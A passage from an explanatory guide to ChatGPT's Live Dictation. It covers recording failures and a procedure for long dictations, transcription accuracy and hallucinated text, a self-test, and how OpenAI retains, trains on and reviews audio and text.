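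- In the undated thread *Anyone else notice how OpenAI recently removed the speech to text option?*, a user describes a cut-off after two or three minutes. An update had also removed the recording timer, so the user had to watch a clock while talking.
- In 2025, a user who often dictated for ten minutes at a time estimated in *Voice Input on ChatGPT App Needs Reliability Improvements* that 5–10% of recordings vanished, sometimes without an error message.

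These threads can't show how common the problem was, because people whose recordings work rarely post about it. The 5–10% figure is one person's guess. But users consistently reported that longer recordings failed more often and that the app usually kept no audio they could recover.

Android users in *Bug Report* also describe failures with short messages, some only a few seconds long, around 28 April and on 5 May 2026. OpenAI acknowledged wider faults that spring. Pingoru's *ChatGPT Dictation Elevated Error Rate* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status notices, lists a fault lasting about three and a half hours on 2 April, and Pingoru's *Elevated transcription failures affecting ChatGPT & Codex* (2026) lists one lasting about 15 hours on 7 and 8 May. The forum failures fall outside both periods, so dictation can fail for some users when OpenAI has announced no outage.

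Since 7 August 2026, the ChatGPT iPhone app has automatically retried once when a connection problem or timeout interrupts dictation. The release notes list this change only for iOS and don't describe what happens to the audio if the retry also fails.

### A procedure for long recordings

1. Start a new chat and dictate one sentence to check that dictation is working.
2. Silence calls and alarms, and keep ChatGPT open on the screen.
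3. Say what you want ChatGPT to do before you give the details.
4. Announce each part as you reach it.
5. At the end of each part, check that new text is still appearing. If it isn't, stop recording.
6. If losing the recording would be costly, stop at that natural break and wait for the transcript.
7. Copy the transcript into a notes app.
8. Dictate the next part into the same message, and send the message when it is complete.

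The organiser might begin with "Turn this into a handover guide for someone who has never run the fair," and then say "Part one, permits." If the recording breaks off later, the surviving text will still contain the request. Announcing the parts makes gaps easier to spot, because a transcript that jumps from part two to part four is missing something. It may also keep her from digressing into details her successor doesn't need.

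She doesn't have to speak in perfect order. OpenAI says on its Academy site that ChatGPT is designed to handle pauses, restarts and conversational phrasing. But that statement isn't a test of 25-minute accounts, so she should make important corrections explicit. If she says early on that the fair needs 40 volunteers and later remembers that it was 55, saying "Correction to part three, 55 volunteers" is safer than mentioning the new number in passing.

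One forum user found that messages that switched between subjects failed more often. Switching subjects shouldn't make speech harder to transcribe, so those messages probably failed more because they were longer.

The case for stopping between parts is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that 5% of ten-minute recordings fail, the lower end of the forum user's guess, and that the risk builds up evenly with time. A 25-minute recording would then fail about 12% of the time:

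1 − 0.95^2.5 ≈ 0.12

If the organiser records five parts of five minutes instead, the chance that at least one fails is still about 12%, but she loses five minutes per failure rather than 25. Her average loss falls from three minutes to about 40 seconds. The real risk with Live Dictation may be much lower, but splitting the recording would still reduce the average loss by about the same proportion.

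Five minutes is a reasonable length to start with, and she can record longer parts once her device has proved reliable. If she could easily repeat the story, she might as well talk for the full 25 minutes. The main benefit of removing the limit is that she can choose where to stop, whereas the old version could cut her off mid-thought.

Step 8 depends on the microphone button staying available once the message box contains text. It has on Android since the August change, but an iPhone user in *I can no longer use voice to resume a prompt* lost the button after an app update. If the button is missing, a user can move each part to a notes app, dictate the next into the empty box, and paste all the parts back into ChatGPT at the end. Sending the parts separately would be clumsier because ChatGPT would answer each one, and it can use up a message allowance faster, as one forum user complained.

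If she couldn't repeat the account, she should also record it on a second device. If dictation fails, a paid subscriber can upload that file to ChatGPT. A free user can play it back into the microphone, as the Android user with the frequent failures did, sometimes three times for one recording. Another user suggests recording an iPhone voice memo and pasting its transcript into the chat, though that transcript is less accurate. Subscribers with a Mac could instead use Record mode, which can offer to upload a recording that hasn't yet reached OpenAI.

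### How failures show

Most of the signs below come from users of the earlier version, so the wording may have changed. The negative timer comes from *Bug report on ChatGPT, Dictate button*, and "No speech detected" comes from *Systemic Voice Input Failure and User Gaslighting*, where the message appeared even though the user had spoken. In *Transcription bug in the app is still a thing*, users describe a loading symbol that never stopped, even for five-second messages. One of them inspected the app's network traffic and found OpenAI's server returning a speech recognition error, so the user's connection was not the cause.

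| What the user sees | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Live text stops while the user is still talking | A weak connection or a fault in the service | Pause for a few seconds. If no words appear, stop recording and copy any text that arrives |
| The timer starts at a negative number | The recording did not start properly | Stop at once and start again |
| A red "Error" soon after the start | A fault in the app or the service | Try the website or another device |
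| "Network error" after the recording ends | The upload or transcription timed out | Retry before leaving the chat, on a better connection if possible |
| "No speech detected" or "didn't quite catch that" | The service could not process the audio | Test one sentence before repeating anything long |
| A loading symbol that never stops | Often a server fault | Test a short message. If that fails too, wait |
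| A transcript that ends early, perhaps with "Thanks for watching" | Transcription broke off, and the model invented an ending | Delete the invented words and dictate the missing part again |
| No text and no error message | The app has lost the recording | Use the backup recording, or dictate that part again |

It is unclear whether text already on the screen survives when Live Dictation fails. The organiser can test this before she records anything important by dictating for a minute, switching the phone to aeroplane mode, talking for a few more seconds and stopping. If the first minute of text is still in the message box, she will probably lose only the last few words when a connection drops. If the box is empty, she should keep the parts short.

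## How to check the transcript before sending it

The usual measure of mistakes in a transcript is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. In an example from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, someone says "the cat sat on the mat", and the transcript reads "cat is on the big mat". The first "the" is missing, "is" has replaced "sat", and "big" is extra. That is three errors in six spoken words, so the error rate is 50%. Because extra words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

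The formula gives every mistake the same weight, however much or little it matters. Suppose a parent dictates two messages of 20 words each.

| Words spoken | Transcript | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please give Leo fifteen milligrams of the medicine after dinner and call me tonight if he still has a fever. | Please give Leo **fifty** milligrams of the medicine after dinner and call me tonight if he still has a fever. | One substitution | 1 / 20 = 5% |
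| Hi Priya, I am going to bring the cake on Saturday, so you do not need to bake anything yourself. | **Hey** Priya, I am going to bring the cake Saturday, **and** so you do not need to bake anything yourself. | One substitution, one deletion, one insertion | 3 / 20 = 15% |

The message about medicine has a lower error rate than the message about the cake, but it could lead someone to give a child more than three times the right dose. The cake message needs no correction.

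Some researchers therefore measure whether a transcript preserves the meaning. *mu-bench* (2026), which gives "hi" and "hey" as an example of a harmless difference, uses a language model to judge each utterance and reports the share with a significant error. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 systems on 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 exact values, such as identifiers, file paths and commands, or about five per recording. Word error rate was a poor guide to which systems got these values right. Even the best system got at least one value wrong in nearly a third of the recordings.

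### Errors to look for

*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to ordinary dictation. It compared eleven live transcription systems on 106 dictated English messages, including GPT-Live-Transcribe, the OpenAI model that seems most likely to be behind Live Dictation. One member of the research team read all the messages aloud, and the team works for a company that makes dictation software.

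Names deserve the most attention. GPT-Live-Transcribe got 90.2% of the words in names right, compared with 95.7% of other words. The messages contained only 183 words in names, so chance could explain the gap for this model, but all the systems did worse on names. A name that comes up several times may be wrong each time. If the message is only for ChatGPT, typing "The name is Marcus throughout" at the end is quicker than fixing every instance.

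Some number errors are harmless because only the format changes. When the script had a number in digits, GPT-Live-Transcribe wrote it in words 45% of the time, such as "seven" for "7". Differences in number format made up about 16% of its English errors.

A wrong value is rarer but worse. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026), GPT-Live, the model family behind ChatGPT Voice, had a word error rate of only 1.47% but got four of 140 amounts wrong (2.86%), too few for a precise estimate.

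Negations are easy to overlook because they are short. A missing "not" counts as one deletion error, but it reverses the meaning of the sentence. "Can" and "can't" also sound similar in fast speech, so "cannot" is safer to dictate when the difference matters.

Dictation can replace a technical term with a common word that sounds like it. Other mistakes are only a letter or two off, such as "request" for "requests". Mansoor and colleagues found that these near-misses and changes of number format together made up between a third and a half of the wrong words. For a drug name or a part number, it is safest to copy the spelling from the label.

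Missing passages are hard to notice because the sentences on either side can still make sense. On whispered speech, two models from AssemblyAI dropped the last three or more words from four of the 16 messages, and nothing in the text showed that they were missing. GPT-Live-Transcribe left out only about 1% of the whispered words. A speaker can check for gaps by listing the points they meant to make, finding each one in the transcript, and reading the final sentence carefully. This also catches text lost when a long recording fails.

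### Invented text

Sometimes a transcript contains words that nobody said. Researchers call this hallucination, and the best-known study of it concerns a much older OpenAI system.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's Whisper service to transcribe 13,140 short recordings of 437 people, twice each, in April and May 2023. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others formed a comparison group. The team then manually checked cases where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said.

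The researchers found invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. In one, a person said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl the first time it transcribed the recording, and one about dipping sticks in egg wash the second time. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, a made-up name or illness, or a link to a website. The true number of recordings with invented text was probably higher, because the method missed invented text that was the same both times.

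When the team retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced nothing comparable on the same recordings, so the team believed the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison favored the other companies, since Whisper had already failed on these recordings.

*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) later found invented text in transcripts from all seven models it tested, four based on Whisper and three from NVIDIA. People listened to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and marked the invented words in the transcripts. Each model invented text in 21% to 44% of the clips. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the team chose clips on which the models disagreed most. A language model judged that more than a quarter of each model's inventions severely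 changed the meaning. Some inventions appeared in transcripts that were otherwise almost correct, so a transcript that looks good still needs a check.

Silence and noise often trigger invented text. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested Whisper on sounds that contained no speech. One version wrote text for 40.3% of them, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Some newer models do the same. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR wrote text for about 25% of recordings that should have produced none.

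Mansoor and colleagues tested two OpenAI transcription models on ten clips of silence or background noise. Whisper-1, the company's old batch service, wrote text every time, mostly "you" or "Thank you for watching." GPT-Realtime-Whisper, the streaming model from May 2026, wrote nothing. Ten clips are too few to show that the streaming model never invents text, and nobody has published how often Live Dictation does.

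Barański and colleagues found that, on average, ten stock phrases accounted for 55% of each model's inventions. The most common included "you", "thank you" and "okay". These are easy to spot in a dictated message when they appear beside a long pause or at the end. A complete invented sentence on the right subject is much harder to recognise, and only the speaker is likely to notice it.

### Accents, languages, speech impairments and noise

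OpenAI claims that its current transcription models are more accurate across accents, but its announcement gives no figures for any accent. There is also little independent evidence. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) notes that accented, emotional, noisy and conversational speech are all harder to recognize but rarely appear in benchmarks. In Mansoor and colleagues' test, the reader switched between US, South Asian, British and Irish accents, often within one message, so the results can't show how well a system works for someone who has always spoken with one of those accents.

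Differences between languages are much clearer. In the same study, most systems had error rates below 10% on European languages and Mandarin. On Emirati Arabic, the rates ranged from 49% to 62%, partly because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so correctly transcribed words can count as errors. OpenAI has made progress on related dialects. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) tested commercial services on Arabic call-centre recordings and found an error rate of about 19% for GPT-Transcribe, less than half that of the older GPT-4o Transcribe.

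Some systems also drop or translate one of the languages when a speaker switches between them in the middle of a message. GPT-Live-Transcribe did this least often of the eleven systems. It lost a language in 6–7% of recordings that joined English to another language, while Deepgram's model lost one in 99% when the user had selected only English. The recordings changed language between sentences, which is probably easier to transcribe than speech that mixes languages within a sentence.

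For people with speech impairments, the main figures are still the old ones for Whisper. Koenecke and colleagues found invented text in 1.7% of recordings from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from a comparison group. Pauses may explain some of the difference, since 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the comparison group. Mansoor and colleagues did not test impaired speech separately. Anyone who pauses for long periods, for whatever reason, should check carefully for added phrases.

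Other people's voices cause far more errors than a steady hum. When Mansoor and colleagues used recordings from a distant microphone with several people talking in the background, error rates rose to between 39% and 95%, mostly because of missing words. In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026), GPT-4o Transcribe had an error rate of 39% on clean meeting recordings and 47% on noisy ones. Meetings are harder to transcribe than dictation, but the increase shows why it helps to hold the phone close or move to another room.

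### Current benchmark figures

The 3.3% error rate quoted earlier for GPT-Transcribe also appears on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, which covers finished recordings. A model from Alibaba now leads with 1.7%, followed by ElevenLabs' newest with 1.9%. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a separate test for live speech in June, and the best final text at the time had an error rate of 3.6%. The table lists OpenAI's results beside those from Mansoor and colleagues.

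| Test | OpenAI model | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, finished recordings | GPT-Transcribe | 3.3% |
| Artificial Analysis, live speech, final text | GPT-Realtime-Whisper | 5.1% |
| Mansoor and colleagues, dictated messages in a quiet room | GPT-Live-Transcribe | 7.3% |
| Mansoor and colleagues, whispered messages | GPT-Live-Transcribe | 8.8% |
| Mansoor and colleagues, 107 people reading one well-known passage | GPT-Live-Transcribe | 1.3% spoken normally, 2.1% whispered |

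GPT-Live-Transcribe's error rates range from 1.3% to 8.8% because the tests used different speech and different scoring. The 107 people all read the same famous passage, which may have been in the model's training data, and the scoring ignored differences in spelling and number format. For the dictated messages, "seven" in place of "7" counted as an error. Words the reader repeated by accident also counted as errors, because the transcripts were compared with the script. Scoring the same quiet-room transcripts against what the reader actually said lowered the rate from 7.3% to 5.0%.

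Artificial Analysis also removes many small differences before it counts errors. It ignores fillers such as "um", treats "25" and "twenty five" as equal, and accepts either "Mateo" or "Matteo" for an ambiguous name. These rules are sensible for comparing models, but a misspelled name in an email may still bother the person who receives it.

None of these tests used ChatGPT, and an app can make a good model perform badly. In one experiment by Mansoor and colleagues, Whisper had an error rate of 10.1% on whispered speech. Adding a filter meant to remove silence raised the rate to 51.4%, because the filter also removed quiet words. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Live Dictation uses such a filter.

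If Live Dictation performs about as well as GPT-Live-Transcribe, a clear English speaker in a quiet room can expect errors in roughly 5–7% of words. In a 300-word message, that would be 15 to 22 errors, many of them trivial. Wrong capitals and punctuation would add more.

### Whether live text helps people catch errors

Live text shows a mistake as soon as it happens, but it also gives the speaker something to read while they are trying to think. Mansoor and colleagues cite a 2017 study of short phone messages, in which people entered text about three times faster by speaking than by typing but left slightly more errors in the finished message. That supports checking the transcript carefully before sending it. The study compared speech with typing, so it can't show whether people do better with live text visible or hidden.

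Some errors in the provisional text also disappear without the speaker correcting them. In Artificial Analysis' live test, GPT-Realtime-Whisper's error rate fell from 7.5% in the first provisional text after the end of speech to 5.1% in the final text. Part of that fall probably came from the last few words arriving late. For most other models, the two figures were almost the same. Still, if Live Dictation behaves like this OpenAI model, a speaker who stops at every odd word will stop for some mistakes that would have disappeared anyway.

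Live text is more useful for catching large problems than small errors, which the speaker can fix after recording. If the words appear in the wrong language, the speaker can end the recording after 20 seconds instead of discovering the problem after 20 minutes.

A reasonable compromise is to watch the first few sentences, tap the waveform to hide the text, and show it again at a natural break. Anyone unsure whether the live text helps can dictate four similar messages, two with the text visible and two with it hidden, and time each one from the start of speaking until the corrected message is ready. Rereading the messages the next day will show which way left more mistakes.

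### A 300-word test

A short test with the user's own voice and vocabulary is more informative than a general benchmark.

1. Write a passage of about 300 words in the style of a normal message. Include ten names, ten numbers or dates, and ten technical terms or negations.
2. Dictate it in the usual place, on the usual device.
3. Copy the transcript from the message box before correcting anything. There is no need to send it.
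4. Compare it with the passage and count the wrong, missing and extra words. Ignore punctuation, capitals and number format, as well as any words misread or repeated while dictating.
5. Divide the total by the number of words in the passage.
6. Count the mistakes in the 30 important items separately.

Suppose the transcript has 15 errors. The word error rate is 15 / 300, or 5%. Another passage would give a somewhat different result, and a standard formula gives a rough 95% interval for the true rate:

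0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 300) ≈ 0.05 ± 0.025

That is a range from 2.5% to 7.5%. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is too optimistic. A difficult name can be wrong every time it appears, and one burst of noise can garble a whole sentence.

Mansoor and colleagues estimated uncertainty by resampling whole messages, which allows for errors that occur together. For GPT-Live-Transcribe on 73 quiet messages, or roughly 7,400 words, their interval was about one percentage point either side, compared with about 0.6 from the simple formula. Widening the 300-word interval by the same proportion makes it roughly 1% to 9%.

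One test is therefore enough to judge whether dictation is broadly usable, but not whether a phone with a 5% error rate is better than a laptop with 7%. Testing three different passages, 900 words in all, would narrow the wider interval to about 2.4 points either side. Repeating one passage three times would help less, because the same words would probably cause errors each time.

A perfect score on the important items doesn't prove that the system is reliable either, because a system that gets one in ten wrong still has about a 4% chance of getting 30 in a row right. People also tend to speak more smoothly when they read aloud than when they make up a message as they go, so the test will probably slightly overstate the system's accuracy.

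### How much checking a message needs

A casual question needs only a glance. If someone asks what to cook with leeks and the transcript reads "leaks", ChatGPT will almost certainly understand. A more serious mistake will usually show in the answer, and the user can ask again. A missing "not" is still worth looking for in a question such as which foods a guest with an allergy cannot eat.

It's worth reading an email in full once the recording ends, then rechecking the recipient's name, the dates, the amounts and the final sentence. This takes little more than a minute for 300 words. Having the device read the text aloud can reveal a missing word that is easy to overlook on the page, but not a misspelled name that sounds right.

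If ChatGPT will be turning the dictation into a polished email, the user should correct the transcript first. An odd phrase is easy to notice in a rough transcript, but ChatGPT may turn it into a smooth sentence that is still wrong. The user should then read the finished email as well.

For a medical or legal note, the user should check every name, number and negation against something other than memory, such as a prescription label, a contract or a separate recording. Even a low error rate leaves too much risk. If 2.86% of amounts came out wrong, as in the Spanish phone calls, and the errors were independent, a note with 20 amounts would have a 44% chance of containing at least one mistake:

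1 − 0.9714^20 ≈ 0.44

Live Dictation may do better or worse than that. It is safer to dictate the account of what happened, type the doses, dates and sums of money, and have a second person check them against the original documents.

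## What OpenAI keeps, and how to control it

When someone dictates a message to ChatGPT, OpenAI gets both the recording and the text. For example, if a patient dictates her symptoms, corrects the transcript, and asks for a summary for her doctor, OpenAI has the recording of her voice as well as the message she sent. Deleting the chat normally removes both, but each has its own setting for whether OpenAI can use it for training.

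### How long OpenAI keeps the audio and the text

According to OpenAI's help page on dictation, the company keeps a recording for as long as the chat stays in the user's history. If the patient keeps the chat for three years, OpenAI keeps her five-minute recording for those three years too.

OpenAI deletes a recording within 30 days after the user deletes the chat, unless it needs to keep the recording for security or legal reasons. If the user shared the recording for training and OpenAI has already separated it from their account, deleting the chat no longer removes it.

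The help page predates Live Dictation, but the rules seem to have stayed the same. Five days after the announcement, Batista described the same link to chat history and the same 30-day period. Wright quotes the same rule on training. Neither mentions a special rule for recordings longer than ten minutes.

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* describes similar rules for text. A chat stays in the account until the user deletes it or, in a workplace account, until the employer's retention policy removes it. Archiving a chat doesn't change how long it is kept. A deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with much the same exceptions as for audio.

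If the patient deletes her chat on 5 December, both the message and the recording should therefore be gone by 4 January. Neither she nor OpenAI's support staff can restore the chat, so she should copy the summary first.

Deleting the chat may leave files behind. If ChatGPT saved the summary as a document in Library or Space, where it stores files, she has to delete it there as well. The same goes for a backup recording she uploaded as an audio file.

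### Training use of audio and text

ChatGPT has two training settings that are easy to confuse. "Improve the model for everyone" controls whether OpenAI may train its models on the text of chats, and "Include your audio recordings" controls whether it may also train them on the audio.

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* confirms that the text setting is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. That statement doesn't mention the Go plan, so Go subscribers may want to check their own setting. The same page lists a separate training control for voice but doesn't mention dictation. According to the dictation help page, OpenAI may train on a personal user's dictation audio only if the user has chosen to share it, and one switch covers both dictation and spoken conversations.

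In its instructions for ChatGPT Voice, OpenAI tells people who want to share audio to turn on "Improve the model for everyone" and then "Include your audio recordings". Users therefore have to opt in to sharing audio, unlike text, which is shared unless they opt out.

| "Improve the model for everyone" | "Include your audio recordings" | What OpenAI may use for training |
|---|---|---|
| On | Off | The text |
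| On | On | The text and the audio |
| Off | On or off | Neither |

A patient on the free plan who has never opened these settings is therefore sharing the text of what she says but not the audio. That may be only limited reassurance, because the text includes almost everything she said about her symptoms.

Wright's article makes the two settings easy to confuse. Wright quotes OpenAI's rule about audio, then advises readers to turn off "Improve the model for everyone". Turning it off does stop training on both text and audio, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI trains on everyone's voice until they object. The argument that longer dictation will give OpenAI more training data applies to text by default, and to audio only for people who have agreed to share it.

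By contrast, OpenAI doesn't train on content from Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces unless the organisation opts in, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI still stores the chats, and the organisation may have its own rules on how long to keep them and who can see them.

### How to change the settings

These steps stop training on both text and audio for a signed-in user on the web:

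1. Open the account menu and select Settings.
2. Select Data controls.
3. Select "Improve the model for everyone".
4. Turn it off and select Done.

On an iPhone or Android phone, the user opens the sidebar, selects the profile icon to reach Settings, and finds the same switch under Data controls.

Someone willing to share text but not audio can leave "Improve the model for everyone" on and turn off "Include your audio recordings", which is also under Data controls.

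Both choices apply on every device signed in to the account. Since 30 October 2026, OpenAI's phone apps have let people stay signed in to two accounts. Each account has its own settings, so anyone with two personal accounts should check both. Someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in has to turn off "Improve the model for everyone" in each browser. On a linked teenager's account, a parent or guardian may control the choice.

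OpenAI also has two privacy pages with similar names. The Privacy Portal takes formal requests, including one labelled "do not train on my content". The Privacy Center, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September, explains the options and links to them, but the switches are still in Settings.

### What the switches cannot undo

After the patient turns off training, her old chats and the recordings attached to them stay in her history. She has to delete them separately.

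The change also applies only to new conversations. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a new message in an old chat counts as a new conversation, so it is safer to start a fresh chat after changing the setting.

Audio that a user has already shared is harder to withdraw. Suppose the patient turned audio sharing on in June and off in December. OpenAI will not train on her new recordings, but it may keep using older ones that it has separated from her account. Deleting her old chats would remove only the recordings still linked to her. OpenAI's help pages on dictation and Voice don't specify how soon after sharing OpenAI separates recordings from an account, so she can't tell which ones she can still remove.

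If a user rates an answer thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even when the text setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is off. The company doesn't specify whether that includes the dictation audio. Someone who has dictated medical details is therefore safer leaving the answers unrated.

A narrower exception covers Daybreak, one of OpenAI's restricted-access programmes for more sensitive work. OpenAI may use content from Daybreak sessions on a personal account to improve its models, even if the user has opted out. Most people who dictate to ChatGPT won't encounter this.

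ChatGPT's memory, which lets it use details from past chats to personalise answers, also has its own controls. Turning off training doesn't stop ChatGPT from remembering that the patient has migraines.

### Cancelled recordings and deleted sentences

OpenAI's retention rule for dictation is written for recordings that belong to a chat. If a user starts dictating and then cancels, there may be no chat for the recording to belong to. OpenAI's help page doesn't give a deletion date for such a recording or explain whether OpenAI could train on it if audio sharing is on.

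Live Dictation probably makes this gap more important. Under the old batch transcription, cancelling early may have kept the audio on the user's device. Live text requires sending audio to OpenAI's servers before the user can cancel, unless the device transcribes the speech itself, which OpenAI has not suggested. It is safest to assume that OpenAI has received everything said while the microphone was on.

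The same uncertainty affects people who use ChatGPT only for transcription. Someone might dictate an email, copy the text from the message box and paste it into another app without sending it to ChatGPT. No new chat appears in the history, and OpenAI may keep nothing, but it doesn't promise that.

OpenAI's published rules on deletion are incomplete. The 30-day rule plainly covers a dictation if the user sends it and then deletes the chat, but the promise of deletion is less clear if the user cancels instead. This isn't a reason to send something private just to delete it, especially when text training is on.

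OpenAI is clearer about deleting audio from some of its other features. Record mode users can cancel a recording and choose to delete it, according to the feature's help page. In Standard Voice, the older version that transcribes each turn before answering, OpenAI deletes the audio even if transcription fails, unless the user has agreed to share it. OpenAI makes no similar promise for a dictation that ends in a network error.

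Deleting a sentence from the transcript probably doesn't delete it from the recording. Suppose the patient mentions that she stopped taking a prescribed medicine, then decides to tell her doctor in person and removes that sentence before sending. ChatGPT receives the edited message, so the sentence doesn't appear in the chat. But the audio was recorded before the edit, and OpenAI doesn't describe any process for cutting deleted sentences out of it. The recording probably stays with the chat, and if audio sharing is on, OpenAI may train on it.

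OpenAI also doesn't say whether it keeps the original transcript alongside the edited message. If the patient wants to remove the sentence from the recording too, her best option is to delete the whole chat. She can first paste the edited message into a new chat, where OpenAI will receive only text.

### Temporary Chats and locked chats

A Temporary Chat doesn't appear in the user's history or create memories. OpenAI doesn't use it for training but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. For a one-off question about symptoms, a Temporary Chat is simpler than an ordinary chat that the user has to remember to delete.

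These rules clearly cover the text. They probably cover dictation audio too, since it would make little sense to keep the recording longer than the conversation. But OpenAI's dictation rules depend on how long a chat stays in the history, where a Temporary Chat never appears unless the user saves it. The rules don't specify what happens to the recording from an unsaved Temporary Chat.

Saving a Temporary Chat, an option OpenAI began rolling out in August 2026, removes much of the protection. The conversation becomes an ordinary chat, stays in the account until the user deletes it, and follows the account's training setting. If the patient wants only the summary, she can copy it into a document on her own device instead.

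A user can also personalise a Temporary Chat at the start. ChatGPT can then use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, but it still doesn't create new memories. The patient might find this useful if ChatGPT already has her allergies stored. Personalisation is off by default.

Locked chats, which OpenAI introduced on 20 October, hide a conversation from the ordinary history and search until the user enters a four-digit PIN or unlocks it with the device's own security check. This helps if a relative picks up the phone, but the chat remains in the account, and OpenAI's retention and training rules stay the same. The recording presumably remains too, because hiding a chat doesn't delete it.

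### Human review of conversations

People read some ChatGPT conversations as part of training. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* on 14 September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts and rate ChatGPT's answers. The report relied on leaked internal documents and real prompts. Some of the material included whole conversations and sensitive personal details.

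The contractors look for problems such as flattery, condescension and answers in which ChatGPT pretends to be human. They do not see usernames. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information from prompts before the contractors see them, but that some sensitive details get through.

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which is based on Cox's reporting, adds that details are especially likely to get past the filter in shorter sessions. Reviewers may also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, including hobbies, background and possibly location. Removing the patient's name from her message would do little to hide her identity if the attached summary described her job and town.

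The reports don't establish how many conversations people read, but a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose 500 contractors each read 100 conversations a day, five days a week. That would be 250,000 conversations a week. Cox puts the number of ChatGPT users at more than 900 million. If each had one conversation a week, reviewers would read about one in 3,600:

900,000,000 / 250,000 = 3,600

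The real share could be much higher or lower, because the reading speed and number of conversations are guesses. But someone who has dictated a detail they would never tell a stranger may still worry, even if the chance of review is low.

Project Lily is meant to improve the models, so turning off "Improve the model for everyone" should keep new conversations out of it. People may still read them for other reasons. Tech Times UK reports that separate safety teams look for threats of harm or self-harm, and that OpenAI's policy lets a limited number of authorised staff and service providers access content for specific purposes.

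These reports are about written conversations, including dictated messages once the user sends them, and are not evidence that contractors listen to dictation recordings. OpenAI acknowledges that its teams may review audio that people share from ChatGPT Voice, for example to find out what ChatGPT misheard. Dictation uses the same sharing switch, so anyone who turns it on should expect that a person may listen to their recordings too.

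OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in shared Voice clips before training on them, but audio is difficult to make anonymous. A friend or colleague could recognise the speaker's voice even in a clip with no account details or spoken names.

### The 2025 order to preserve chats

OpenAI's exception for legal reasons has affected a very large number of users before. During The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve conversations it would normally have erased within 30 days. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* dates the order to 13 May 2025.

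The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and many developers who used OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt. OpenAI fought the order, arguing that it was far too broad and conflicted with the company's privacy commitments.

The obligation ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. OpenAI returned to its usual practice for new chats, but when it announced the change that October, it still held some data from April to September 2025. It said this data was stored separately from its other systems and that only a small legal and security team could access it. At that point, OpenAI was not giving the data to the newspaper or the court.

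The dispute continued in November 2025, when OpenAI published *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy*, which objected to a demand for 20 million private conversations. A Times spokesperson told reporters that no user's privacy was at risk, because the court had ordered anonymised samples and restricted their use. TechRepublic was less convinced, pointing out that people can often be re-identified from anonymised data.

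It is unclear whether the preservation order covered dictation recordings as well as text, because OpenAI's account refers broadly to ChatGPT content. OpenAI's dictation help page carries a notice that legal developments may affect retention for some services. The notice may be left over from the 2025 case, since it doesn't mention a newer case.

For several months, the order required OpenAI to keep copies of chats that users had deleted and could no longer see. It didn't let OpenAI train on chats that users had excluded from training, so it isn't evidence that the training switches failed. The order is over, but another court could impose a similar one, and no ChatGPT setting would prevent it.

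### How long other features and companies keep audio

OpenAI can store recordings from dictation longer than those from the other features below. The table lists the normal storage periods, before any exceptions for security or legal reasons.

| Feature | How long the company keeps the audio | Training use of the audio |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT dictation | While the chat is in the history, then up to 30 days after deletion | Only if the user chooses to share audio |
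| ChatGPT Voice (Live and Advanced) | 30 days | Only if the user chooses to share audio |
| ChatGPT Voice (Standard) | Until transcription ends, unless the user shares audio | Only if the user chooses to share audio |
| Record mode | Until transcription ends | None |
| Meetings plugin | Until the notes are ready | Not specified in the release notes |
| Claude's dictation | Until transcription ends | None |
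| Apple or Google keyboard dictation | Depends on the provider, device and settings; OpenAI receives only text | Depends on the provider's settings |

If the patient keeps both a dictated chat and a Voice conversation for a year, OpenAI normally deletes the Voice audio after 30 days but keeps the dictation audio for the whole year. Many people would probably expect the opposite, because dictation seems like just a way to enter text. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in its help pages.

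OpenAI keeps less audio from record mode than from dictation, even though a session can last four hours. In workplace accounts, the transcript and summary follow the employer's retention policy, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*. On personal accounts, OpenAI may train on the transcripts and notes if "Improve the model for everyone" is on, and its staff may review them. Record mode is therefore a good choice for a Plus or Pro subscriber with a Mac who mainly wants to avoid long-term storage of their voice, but they should still check that setting.

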